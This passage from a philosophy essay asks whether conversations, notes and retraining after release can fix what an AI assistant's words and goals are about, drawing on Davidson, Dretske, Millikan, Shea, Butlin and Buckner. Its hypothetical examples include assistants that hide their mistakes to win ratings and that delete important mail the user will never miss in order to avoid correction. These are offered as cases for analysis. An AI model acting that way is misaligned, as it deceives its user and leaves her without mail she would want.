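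This objection seems right about the berries, since a map can count against the berry-picker's opinion however sure she is of it. Verheggen could reply that the berry-picker alone decides how to read the map, but the companions also have to decide how to read each other. In *Davidson's second person* (1997), Verheggen herself held that Davidson had not established his claim, though he had supplied much of what a successful argument would need. It is still doubtful that thought requires a second person.

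Talking with another person about a shared world could be one way that words and thoughts acquire their content, even if someone could have thoughts without ever talking to anyone. This weaker claim may be enough to give a user's corrections a role in fixing content. Whether an exchange with an assistant could help fix content in this way depends on what such talk requires.

### Three exchanges with a machine

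An exchange that could help fix content in Davidson's way needs three things:

- an object to which both parties respond
- responses by each party to the other's responses
- a standard of error that neither party sets by say-so

Suppose the email assistant can't see the mailbox and asks its user what she means by "unimportant". She says newsletters, it asks about receipts, and she says to keep them. They are responding to each other, but it is hard to find an object they both respond to. They are discussing her wishes, and the assistant has only what she types about them. According to Verheggen, two people can't triangulate on something inside one of them.

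The chat may also seem to lack an independent standard of error, because the user is the final authority on what she wants. If she says she wants the receipts, the assistant can hardly tell her that she doesn't. Whatever seems right to her would then be right, which is the problem Verheggen finds with the solitary speaker.

But the user's authority has limits. Verheggen gives speakers authority over what they mean without making them infallible. Once a speaker's words have a meaning, her later judgments about it only report that meaning. Similarly, the user who approved the deletion of a folder that held her tenancy agreement was mistaken about whether she wanted it gone. She can also fail to make herself understood, if the assistant takes "miss" in a way she didn't intend. Her answer settles the matter only in cases such as the receipts she had never thought about, where she is making a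 decision and has nothing to get wrong.

So there is a standard of error for most of her wishes, but the chat gives the assistant little access to it. The assistant can point out that she has contradicted herself, and she will then say which remark to ignore, but it can't look in the folder. The chat falls short of triangulation mainly because the two of them have nothing to look at together, and only in small part because she has the last word.

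The chat can still be useful. Thornton asks what would happen to the argument if two people communicated only in writing, each with her own maps and diaries. Verheggen needn't deny that they understand each other, since she accepts that people explain many words using other words. The user can likewise explain "unimportant" to the assistant using the word "newsletters", provided something else has already given "newsletters" a meaning.

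The situation is different if the agent and its user sort the same mailbox. Suppose a message arrives from the landlord's new company. The agent leaves it in the inbox, and the user moves it to the junk folder. The agent then points out that the message gives the address on her lease, so she looks again and moves it back. Both have responded to the message and to what the other did with it, and the lease settled their disagreement. If the agent had instead sent every later message from that company to the junk folder because she had done so once, it would have been deferring to her.

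The lease shows who sent the message, but not whether the message matters to her. If she knows exactly what a message is and wants it gone, there is usually nothing more to discuss. But many of her judgments about importance depend on facts about the mail that she and the agent can both check.

Ludwig's objections still apply. The two of them share the text of the message, the server that delivered it and the landlord who wrote it, just as the television viewers share the screen and the studio. The agent may also be sorting by some feature she has never noticed, such as the length of the sender's address. They could rule out some of these possibilities, but never all of them, by sorting messages that have one feature without the other. Verheggen would add that ruling out features isn't enough, because the agent itself has to take the messages as alike in the relevant respect.

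A robot in a kitchen comes closest to the examples Davidson had in mind. Its user has asked for her cup, and the robot holds up a blue one and asks, "This cup?" She nods. They can both perceive the cup, and the robot's camera also registers her nod. She isn't responding to the image inside the camera, so the cup is a better candidate than the image for what "this" refers to. Her nod doesn't settle which aspect of the cup matters, because she may be accepting this particular cup, any blue cup, or anything that holds coffee. Her responses to a white cup and a blue bowl would help to distinguish these possibilities.

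Both of them could also be wrong, since neither decides whether the thing is a cup. She could even be wrong about whether it is hers, though that may seem to be up to her. She might turn it over and find her sister's name on the bottom.

We can't tell from the robot's behavior alone whether this is linguistic triangulation. Davidson required each party to recognize that the other is responding to the same object. A robot that treats her nod merely as a trigger for releasing whatever it is holding doesn't meet that condition. It is no closer to linguistic triangulation than the lionesses are, and may be further from it if it never connects her nod with the cup. A robot that took her nod as a judgment about the cup, and one that could be mistaken, would meet the condition.

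### Triangulation or more data

There is a good case for counting the mailbox and kitchen exchanges as triangulation. Verheggen doesn't require the parties to start without a language. Her examples include a child with a teacher, two people who don't understand each other's languages, and two people who mostly understand each other but need to point at something to make a particular remark clear. A user and a language-model agent are most like the last pair.

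They could settle a small but real part of what "unimportant" means. Suppose they sort several hundred messages, disagree about some, and resolve the disagreements by looking at the mail, so that "unimportant" comes to cover expired offers but not expired warranties. If nothing in her earlier habits or values had decided whether expired warranties were unimportant, there was no fact about it before, and the exchange helped create one. The meaning could belong to the two of them alone, since on Davidson's view speakers need only make themselves understood to each other.

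The case against calling this exchange triangulation starts from the robot's question. To ask about "this cup", the robot must already have a word for cups and the idea that its guess could be wrong. If it has both, it could think before the user answered, and her nod just gives it more data, about which cup she wants, as the answer to any clarifying question would. If it has neither, it hasn't really asked anything, and only the user is thinking about a cup. Davidson similarly says that a mouse with the right vocal cords could learn to say "cheese" without meaning anything by it.

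This argument shows that a clarifying question can't be how a system first acquires language. But people who already speak still settle the meanings of words together, so having a language doesn't prevent an exchange from fixing something new. One answer can also both reveal what a speaker already meant and settle something she hadn't decided. When the agent asks about a warranty, the user's answer may be evidence of what she already meant about appliances and also a decision about umbrellas.

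The argument limits how much any one exchange can contribute. According to Verheggen, a speaker can mean *table* by "table" only after numerous exchanges involving many words and many features of the world. A few nods in a kitchen wouldn't be enough, so most of the meaning of the robot's words would have to come from elsewhere. For a language model, the obvious source is its training text, written by people who had spent their lives talking with others about tables and cups. But Verheggen quotes Davidson as requiring a history that leads back "directly or indirectly, to triangular experiences", and Davidson was writing about a person's own history. Someone who thinks language models can meet this requirement would have to argue that they can borrow content from a language community.

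Whatever an exchange fixes may not last. Verheggen describes meaning something by a word as a capacity that a speaker keeps exercising and could lose through disuse, as a skier who never skis loses the ability to ski. An agent with fixed weights keeps what it has worked out with its user only in its context or its notes. If compaction of the context removes the discussion of warranties, as it removed Yue's instruction to wait for approval, the agent may go back to treating warranties as unimportant. On Verheggen's view, having once had the discussion wouldn't be enough for the agent still to mean what it had meant.

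### Sharing a word without sharing a goal

Even if the mailbox exchange succeeds completely, and the agent comes to mean by "unimportant" exactly what its user means, the agent could still be motivated by something else. If the same jeweler had taught a house-sitter and a burglar to recognize valuable jewelry, they would sort a drawer the same way, even though the house-sitter wants to keep the valuable pieces safe and the burglar wants to steal them.

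The two assistants from the earlier examples are in a similar position. The one that serves the user's wishes needs the concept of mail she would miss so that it can keep that mail. The one that avoids her corrections needs the same concept because she tends to complain when she misses something. Sorting mail with her could make the concept more definite for either assistant. Each could then better pursue the goal it already had, but the more definite concept would not turn one goal into the other.

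The assistant that avoids corrections may still share her concept of important mail. Suppose it can explain that she would want her old friend's letter if she knew about it, but deletes the letter because she will never find out. It understands the difference between important mail and mail she complains about, and doesn't care about that difference. Similarly, a student who copies an answer to avoid a bad grade can know what it would be to work the answer out. Some systems may have only the concept of mail she complains about, and they would fail to learn what Davidson thought punishment couldn't teach.

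Davidson would resist a sharp separation between concepts and motives. He held that there are no beliefs without desires and no desires without beliefs, and that we explain what someone does by attributing both together. An agent's conduct therefore helps determine what it wants. But sharing a concept doesn't make two creatures want the same things, just as the burglar's knowledge of jewelry doesn't make him want to protect it.

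In the second half of his book with Verheggen, Myers tries to connect the two more directly. Ludwig reports that Davidson thought an interpreter has to find a speaker largely right in his values as well as his beliefs. Myers extends the triangulation argument to values and concludes that speakers share objective values. He also attributes to Davidson the view that people's wants, taken as a whole, are sensitive to their beliefs about what is worth wanting. If that is true, and an agent came to share its user's beliefs about what is worth keeping, those beliefs would almost certainly have some influence on what the agent wants.

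Ludwig doubts that Davidson held this view of wants. He thinks a Humean view, on which wants don't answer to beliefs about value in this way, can account for the same considerations if it uses decision theory. The burglar's case would then be one of shared knowledge and separate aims, as it first appeared.

Even if Myers is right, his conclusion is about what people value on the whole. It could rule out an agent that understood its user perfectly but shared none of her values. It would help much less in deciding whether an agent aims to serve her wishes or to avoid her corrections, because many people with decent values also go to some trouble to avoid complaints. An agent could want most of what she wants and still care more about avoiding her corrections than about her friend's letter.

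Triangulation is particularly hard to apply to this letter. The two goals lead to different actions when she won't notice a loss, but triangulation requires both parties to respond to the same object. If the assistant deletes the letter before she sees it, she has no response to it that the assistant could consider. The standard they settled on over other messages still applies, because on Verheggen's account speakers decide together what their words mean, but not which things those words are true of. The letter is important by that standard, and the assistant may know this when it deletes the letter.

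## What other theories of content say about interaction after deployment

Davidson held that content depends on conversation. Most other philosophers who have tried to explain content appeal to how a system learned, how it would correct itself, which community's words it uses, or what best explains its behavior. They disagree about whether anything a user does after deployment can help determine what her assistant's goal is about.

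Four versions of the email assistant show where the theories disagree. The first has fixed weights and no memory between conversations. The second also has fixed weights but keeps notes. The third is regularly retrained by its developer on users' ratings. The fourth never changes, but its owner moves it from a household inbox to a law firm that is suing shops over misleading advertisements, where the promotions it has always thrown out are evidence.

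Most of these theories were developed for perceptions and beliefs, so applying them to goals takes a further step. For example, a state inside the assistant could be about bills regardless of what the assistant is trying to do with them.

### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske began with the idea that an internal state is about whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. This makes mistakes hard to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her state is about whatever causes it, it is about cats or small foxes, and she hasn't made a mistake.

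In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske separated a learning period from everything that follows. During learning, a state N comes to occur only when some condition F holds, so that P(F | N) = 1, and this fixes F as N's content. Afterward, other things can trigger N, and when they do, N misrepresents.

Suppose training left the assistant with a state that occurred only in response to genuine bills, and after release a scammer's fake bill triggers that state. If the learning period ended at release, the assistant has made a mistake. This is so even if the user is also fooled and thanks the assistant for flagging the bill, because her thanks come after the learning period and can't change what the state is about.

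Jerry Fodor objected in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that the end of the learning period is arbitrary. People have no moment when they stop learning a concept and start using it. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2021) cites studies of experts who keep getting better at recognizing things for decades. Deployment seems to mark a better boundary, because a model with frozen weights does, in one sense, stop learning on a known date.

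But a sharp boundary can still be arbitrary. If the fake bill triggers the state on the last day of training, that counts against the claim that the state is about genuine bills alone. The same response the next morning counts only as a mistake, even though the weights could be identical on both days. The developer may have chosen the date training ended to beat a competitor.

Fodor also objected that we should consider what would have triggered the state during learning, not only what did. If a good fake would have triggered it, the state was always about genuine bills or good fakes, even if nobody happened to present a fake. Changing when the learning period ends doesn't answer this objection.

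Requiring a state to correlate perfectly with what it represents also causes problems. Buckner notes that learners make mistakes during training, so few states would meet this requirement. A state that does meet it can correlate perfectly with more than one thing. In the original CoinRun levels, a state that correlated perfectly with the coin also correlated perfectly with the far right of the level.

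Notes and retraining again make it unclear when learning ends. An assistant that writes notes keeps learning after release, at least if the notes are part of the assistant. Retraining restarts the learning period, so fake bills that users have marked as genuine could become part of what the state is about. The assistant at the law firm has learned nothing new, so its states are still about household junk and the firm is using the wrong tool.

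### Functions that come from selection

Dretske later appealed to functions to explain content, as other defenders of *teleosemantics* did. These theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, which is usually the effect that explains why selection kept it or others like it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A heart that fails to pump still has that function. Likewise, a state can have the function of tracking bills even if it sometimes fails to track them.

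In Ruth Millikan's version, a state's content depends on what uses the state. A visual signal makes a frog flick out its tongue, and this helped the frog's ancestors only when food was present. On her view, the signal is therefore about food, although small dark pellets also trigger it.

Functions can change over time. Penguins' flippers, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evolved from wings but no longer have the function of flight. Some philosophers conclude that only recent selection counts. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defends a "very modern history" theory, on which learning from feedback can create a function within an individual's lifetime, sometimes in a single episode. For example, if someone presses a key when a certain picture appears because doing so has earned her points, her habit has a function even though evolution never selected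 it.

On this view, interaction after deployment partly fixes what a system's goals are about when it selects among the system's dispositions. Retraining on ratings does this by strengthening some dispositions and weakening others. Notes could do it without any change in the weights. Justin Garson has argued that selection doesn't require copying, and that keeping some things while discarding others is enough. If so, a memory that keeps the notes that led to good results and drops the rest would give the surviving notes functions. A note that the agent writes once and never tests would have no function of this kind.

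If the assistant has fixed weights and no memory, a correction is lost when the conversation ends, so later selection can't preserve it. Moving the assistant to the law firm doesn't by itself give it a new function either. It would acquire one only when feedback there began to shape what it does.

### Butlin on which learners have goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what kind of learning produces goals as well as functions. A heart, for example, has a function but no goal. Butlin compares AlexNet, which learned to label photographs, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games. After each photograph, AlexNet's training gave it the correct label, and its answer didn't affect which photograph came next. DQN received only the game score as feedback, and its moves changed what it saw next, so it had to learn which moves led to good positions later.

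DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount rate, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose an email assistant learns this way with a γ of 0.9. Asking a question gives a reward of −1, and clearing the inbox correctly after the answer gives a reward of 10. Once the assistant has learned the value of clearing the inbox, the first two terms give asking a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the assistant comes to ask because asking leads to clearing the inbox correctly.

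Butlin thinks this sensitivity to later results is what makes a system an agent, a system with goals. An assistant that had only imitated transcripts of good questions might ask the same questions, but he would not count it as an agent, because it never learned from the results of asking them. For the same reason, he denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents.

By Butlin's criteria, it matters what the user rates. If she rates isolated replies, and we treat each reply as one action, her ratings resemble payouts from a row of slot machines. Butlin says that learning which machine pays best doesn't make a system an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. If she rates an afternoon's work in which early questions affect later choices, training on her ratings is a better candidate for producing a goal. We could also treat each word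 as an action, since each word changes the context for the next, and then even ratings of isolated replies might be enough to produce a goal.

Butlin holds that a system remains an agent after training if its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. So on this account, an assistant with fixed weights, such as the one at the law firm, keeps the goal it had at release, and conversations with users don't change it.

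### What users want or what they rate highly

A separate question is whether training on ratings can connect a language model to anything outside language. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the lists of numbers inside a model can refer to things in the world without a human reader interpreting them. They argue that the model's states must carry information about the world and must have the function of carrying it. The states can carry this information indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote the training text.

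Human feedback can give a model the function of getting facts right. When people rank a model's answers for honesty, the ranking depends partly on whether the answers are true, so training favors internal states that track the facts. A model that later gets a fact wrong has failed to perform that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even a model that often makes mistakes can have states that track the facts, but they don't claim that it understands anything or has a mind.

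On their account, identical weights don't guarantee identical content, because content also depends on history. They imagine an untrained model whose initial weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. Its states would refer to nothing, because no selection had given them functions, although even brief fine-tuning would begin to do so. The duplicate assistant never had the original's conversations, so if those conversations led to retraining, the original's states may have contents that the duplicate's lack.

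The argument from human feedback makes a convincing case that a model's states are tied to something outside language, but a less convincing case about what they are tied to. Ratings track the truth only as far as the raters can recognize it, and developers often train another model to predict the ratings, which moves the training signal a step further from the facts.

Dretske raised a similar problem about sea bacteria that carry tiny magnets. In the wild, following the magnets takes them down to the low-oxygen mud they need. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. For an assistant trained on ratings, her wishes are like the mud and her ratings like the magnetic field.

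Mistaken approvals, such as the user's five mistakes in 100 answers about her mail, count as much in training as correct ones, so when her ratings differ from what she wants, training selects for behavior that matches the ratings.

Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centers in its own brain. The rat acquires a new function through learning, even though pressing the lever does nothing for its survival. An assistant that has learned to win ratings by hiding its mistakes has similarly acquired a new function.

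Shea's other examples suggest a reply. A rat dropped into a tank of water learns to swim to a hidden platform. Ending the unpleasant swim reinforces the behavior, but the behavior's function is to reach the platform. Similarly, we might say that the assistant learned to serve its user and that ratings were only how it learned. This is plausible if serving her was the only way to get good ratings, just as finding the platform is the only way for the rat to end its swim. But the assistant can also get a good rating for a deletion she would regret.

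Dretske's answer to the problem of the bacteria was that a state can be about something distant if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. Suppose an assistant learned from ratings, from what its user restored from the trash and from what she read each Sunday. These signals might have little in common except that they reflect her wishes. Philosophers dispute whether such learning solves the problem, and learning can't help with losses that leave no signal.

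Shea allows that deliberate design gives an artifact a function, so in one sense an assistant built to serve users has the function of serving them. But this function depends on the designer's intentions, and it doesn't explain how the assistant could have a goal of its own. If selection by ratings is all that fixes that goal, "what users rate highly" describes it better than "serving users".

### Buckner's forward-looking theory

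Buckner bases content on how a system is likely to correct itself. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't explain why this was a mistake. On his theory, her concept was already about cats because, once she found out about such mistakes, she would very probably learn to stop applying it to tigers.

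More exactly, suppose that a state currently responds to a set of features F in an environment E. Its content is the property F⁺ that the system's error correction makes the state likely to track better in E, if the state changes at all. The system doesn't need to know what F⁺ is. An animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking, hears none, and gives more weight to quacking next time. Changes that lead to more failed predictions tend not to last.

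On Buckner's account, a frog that will snap at pellets forever doesn't have this kind of content, because it can't correct itself.

He supports the theory with an experiment on ravens, which guard their hidden food when another raven is watching. Researchers trained ravens to steal food they had seen through a peephole. Later, the ravens hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as if they were being watched, although they could see no eyes or head. This suggests they represented seeing, and not just the direction of another bird's gaze. A similar test would give the assistant an unfamiliar kind of evidence about what its user wants, such as seeing her take a letter back out of the trash, and check whether it used that evidence.

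On this theory, a model with fixed weights and no memory is much like the frog, except that it can make corrections within a conversation. An assistant that keeps notes could do better if it revised them when its own predictions failed. Retraining on ratings doesn't automatically qualify. Buckner excludes learning in which an outside supervisor marks each answer right or wrong, because the supervisor would then supply the content that the theory is supposed to explain. But a user's complaint can count if the assistant had predicted that she would be pleased, because it has then detected an error in its own prediction.

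Feedback that rewards mistakes is a hard test for the theory. Suppose the assistant deletes the landlord's notice of a rent increase as junk and predicts that the user will be satisfied. She hasn't seen the notice, so she thanks the assistant. Because its prediction came true, the assistant has no reason to change.

Buckner considers the worry that his theory makes every revision correct by definition. He replies that a bad revision leads to more failed predictions, so a system that is working properly will tend to move away from it. This reply works for the rent notice if the landlord writes again to ask why the user is still paying the old rent, because an assistant that expected nothing important from him then has an error to learn from. It fails for the old friend's letter if the friend never writes again. The assistant's idea of important mail will then come to cover only mail whose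 loss causes trouble. On Buckner's theory, the idea was about such mail all along, so losing the friend's letter does not count as a mistake.

The theory also has a strange consequence for two identical assistants that can learn on their own, if one is installed for an attentive user and the other for a user who thanks it whatever it does. The assistants are likely to revise their states in different directions, so those states could already differ in content before either user has typed a word. This theory gives later interaction a larger role than any other theory does, but content depends mainly on which interactions are likely. An actual exchange changes the content only if it unexpectedly sends the assistant toward a different endpoint. Moving a learning assistant to the law firm could change its content at once, because learning there would lead to a different endpoint.

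Shea rejects forward-looking accounts of function because almost any behavior might prove useful in some possible future, and because later events can't explain why a system acts as it does now. Buckner avoids some of these problems by counting only likely revisions that the system makes for itself, and he wants content to help predict those revisions as well as present behavior. His theory is promising as an account of what a concept is about, but it helps less with goals, since an assistant could become very good at predicting what would please its user without wanting to please her.

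### Content borrowed from a community

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints. We naturally say that the patient has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other condition he calls by the same name. He uses the word as a member of a community whose experts know more than he does, and according to *social externalism*, that community helps determine what he is thinking about.

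This account can be extended to a medical chatbot. The chatbot has never had a headache, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most of us can refer to enriched uranium without having had any contact with it. A chatbot's lack of sensation might be one more kind of incomplete understanding. The case is stronger if the chatbot's job concerns patients' headaches, such as deciding who needs a doctor, than if its only job is to predict the next word.

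If this is right, the assistant's words have most of their content before the user says anything. When she explains that a warranty isn't the same as a receipt, she tells the assistant about a distinction that English speakers already draw. Writing her explanation in a note or training it into the weights doesn't change that. A private usage that the two of them settle together, as in triangulation, would be an exception. At the law firm, "discovery" means the formal exchange of evidence, and an assistant that deferred to the lawyers might come to use the word as they do.

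The view applies most directly to a goal that is written down. If the assistant's instructions include "serve the user's wishes", English determines what that sentence means, and misguided ratings won't make "wishes" mean "ratings", however many there are. But the sentence may not be what drives the assistant, and a community can't give the assistant a motive by giving the sentence a meaning.

### Interpretationism and the denial of meaning

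Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), consider the idea that a language model only passes on meaning, as a photocopier does. They show how even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from the human writing it draws on. New names are harder to explain this way. The email assistant might start calling the user's pile of undecided mail "Purgatory", a name no earlier writer had used for that pile.

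According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behavior well. The name would be easier to explain if the assistant had intended to refer to the pile. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that new names could therefore be evidence that language models have such attitudes. They make no claim about consciousness.

For an interpretationist, interaction matters when it changes the pattern that needs explaining. Without memory, "Purgatory" refers to the pile only until the conversation ends. If the assistant writes the name in its notes, it can keep using the name in later conversations, and the best interpretation of the assistant and its notes together will include that use. Retraining can change the pattern more widely. Whether the assistant aims to serve the user or to avoid her corrections depends partly on what it would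 do with the old friend's letter, even if no such letter ever arrives.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that language models' outputs have meaning only for the people who read them. In their thought experiment, as retold by Coelho Mollo and Millière, a brilliant octopus taps an underwater cable between two castaways who send each other messages in English. It learns the patterns in their messages, cuts the cable and starts answering both of them. Its replies may make perfect sense to the castaways, but the octopus doesn't know that the word "coconut" has any connection to coconuts.

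If the assistant's words have no meaning of their own, clarification can't settle what they mean and only changes which words the assistant produces. Someone who holds this view could still say the assistant has a goal in the thin sense that a thermostat has one.

The octopus resembles a model that has only predicted text more than one trained on feedback, since nothing makes the octopus change when its advice about coconuts turns out to be wrong. The comparison may be too simple even for text prediction. Researchers took a model trained on Othello moves and changed its internal state for one square from "yours" to "mine". The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so the state was helping to determine which moves it predicted. But Othello has strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to produce such states only in limited domains.

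### A coin detector in Panama

In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett imagines a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. It enters a certain internal state when it detects one, and if a metal slug triggers that state, the machine has made an error. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where its new job is to accept quarter-balboa coins, which trigger the same state. Accepting one would have been an error in the United States but is correct in the new job, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

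Dennett thinks the meaning of the vending machine's state depends on the job people give the machine, and that no deeper fact settles it. A philosopher who explains content by selection would ask whether anyone chose or kept the machine because it accepts balboas. If it arrived in Panama by accident, its function would still be to detect quarters. For Buckner, the machine resembles the frog, because it can't correct itself in either country. The machine also has no words whose content it could borrow. Those who deny meaning to language models would say that its state only meant something to its owners.

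SayCan, a real robot system, uses a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but the model isn't trained on how those steps turn out. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting the model to the robot adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. RT-2 is different because it was trained further on robot actions, which could give its states new functions.

Unlike the coin detector, the assistant at the law firm can learn about its new job from the lawyers. If they explain that promotions are evidence, it may start keeping them without any change in its weights. If its goal was always to serve whoever it works for, it has then learned something about its new principals, and its goal hasn't changed. If its goal was to get rid of household junk, the explanation gives it no reason to keep the promotions.

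The table shows whether interaction or a change of use after release can help fix content on each view.

| View | Fixed weights, no memory | Fixed weights, with notes | Retrained on ratings | Unchanged, moved to a new use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning period that ends at release | No | Only if writing notes counts as learning | Only if retraining reopens the period | No |
| Functions from selection | No lasting effect | Yes, if notes survive because they worked | Yes, but it favors "what users rate highly" | Not until someone selects it for the new use or feedback there shapes it |
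| Buckner's forward-looking theory | Only through self-correction within a conversation | Yes, if the system revises notes after its own failed predictions | Not through ratings alone | Only if it can correct itself there |
| Social externalism | Mostly no, since the community has already fixed what words mean | Only for usages that user and system settle together | The same as with notes | Possibly, if it defers to a new community |
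| Interpretationism | Within a conversation | Yes, if the notes change what it would do | Yes, if its dispositions change | Yes, if another interpretation now explains it better |
| Denial that outputs have their own meaning | No | No | No | No, though people may read the outputs differently |
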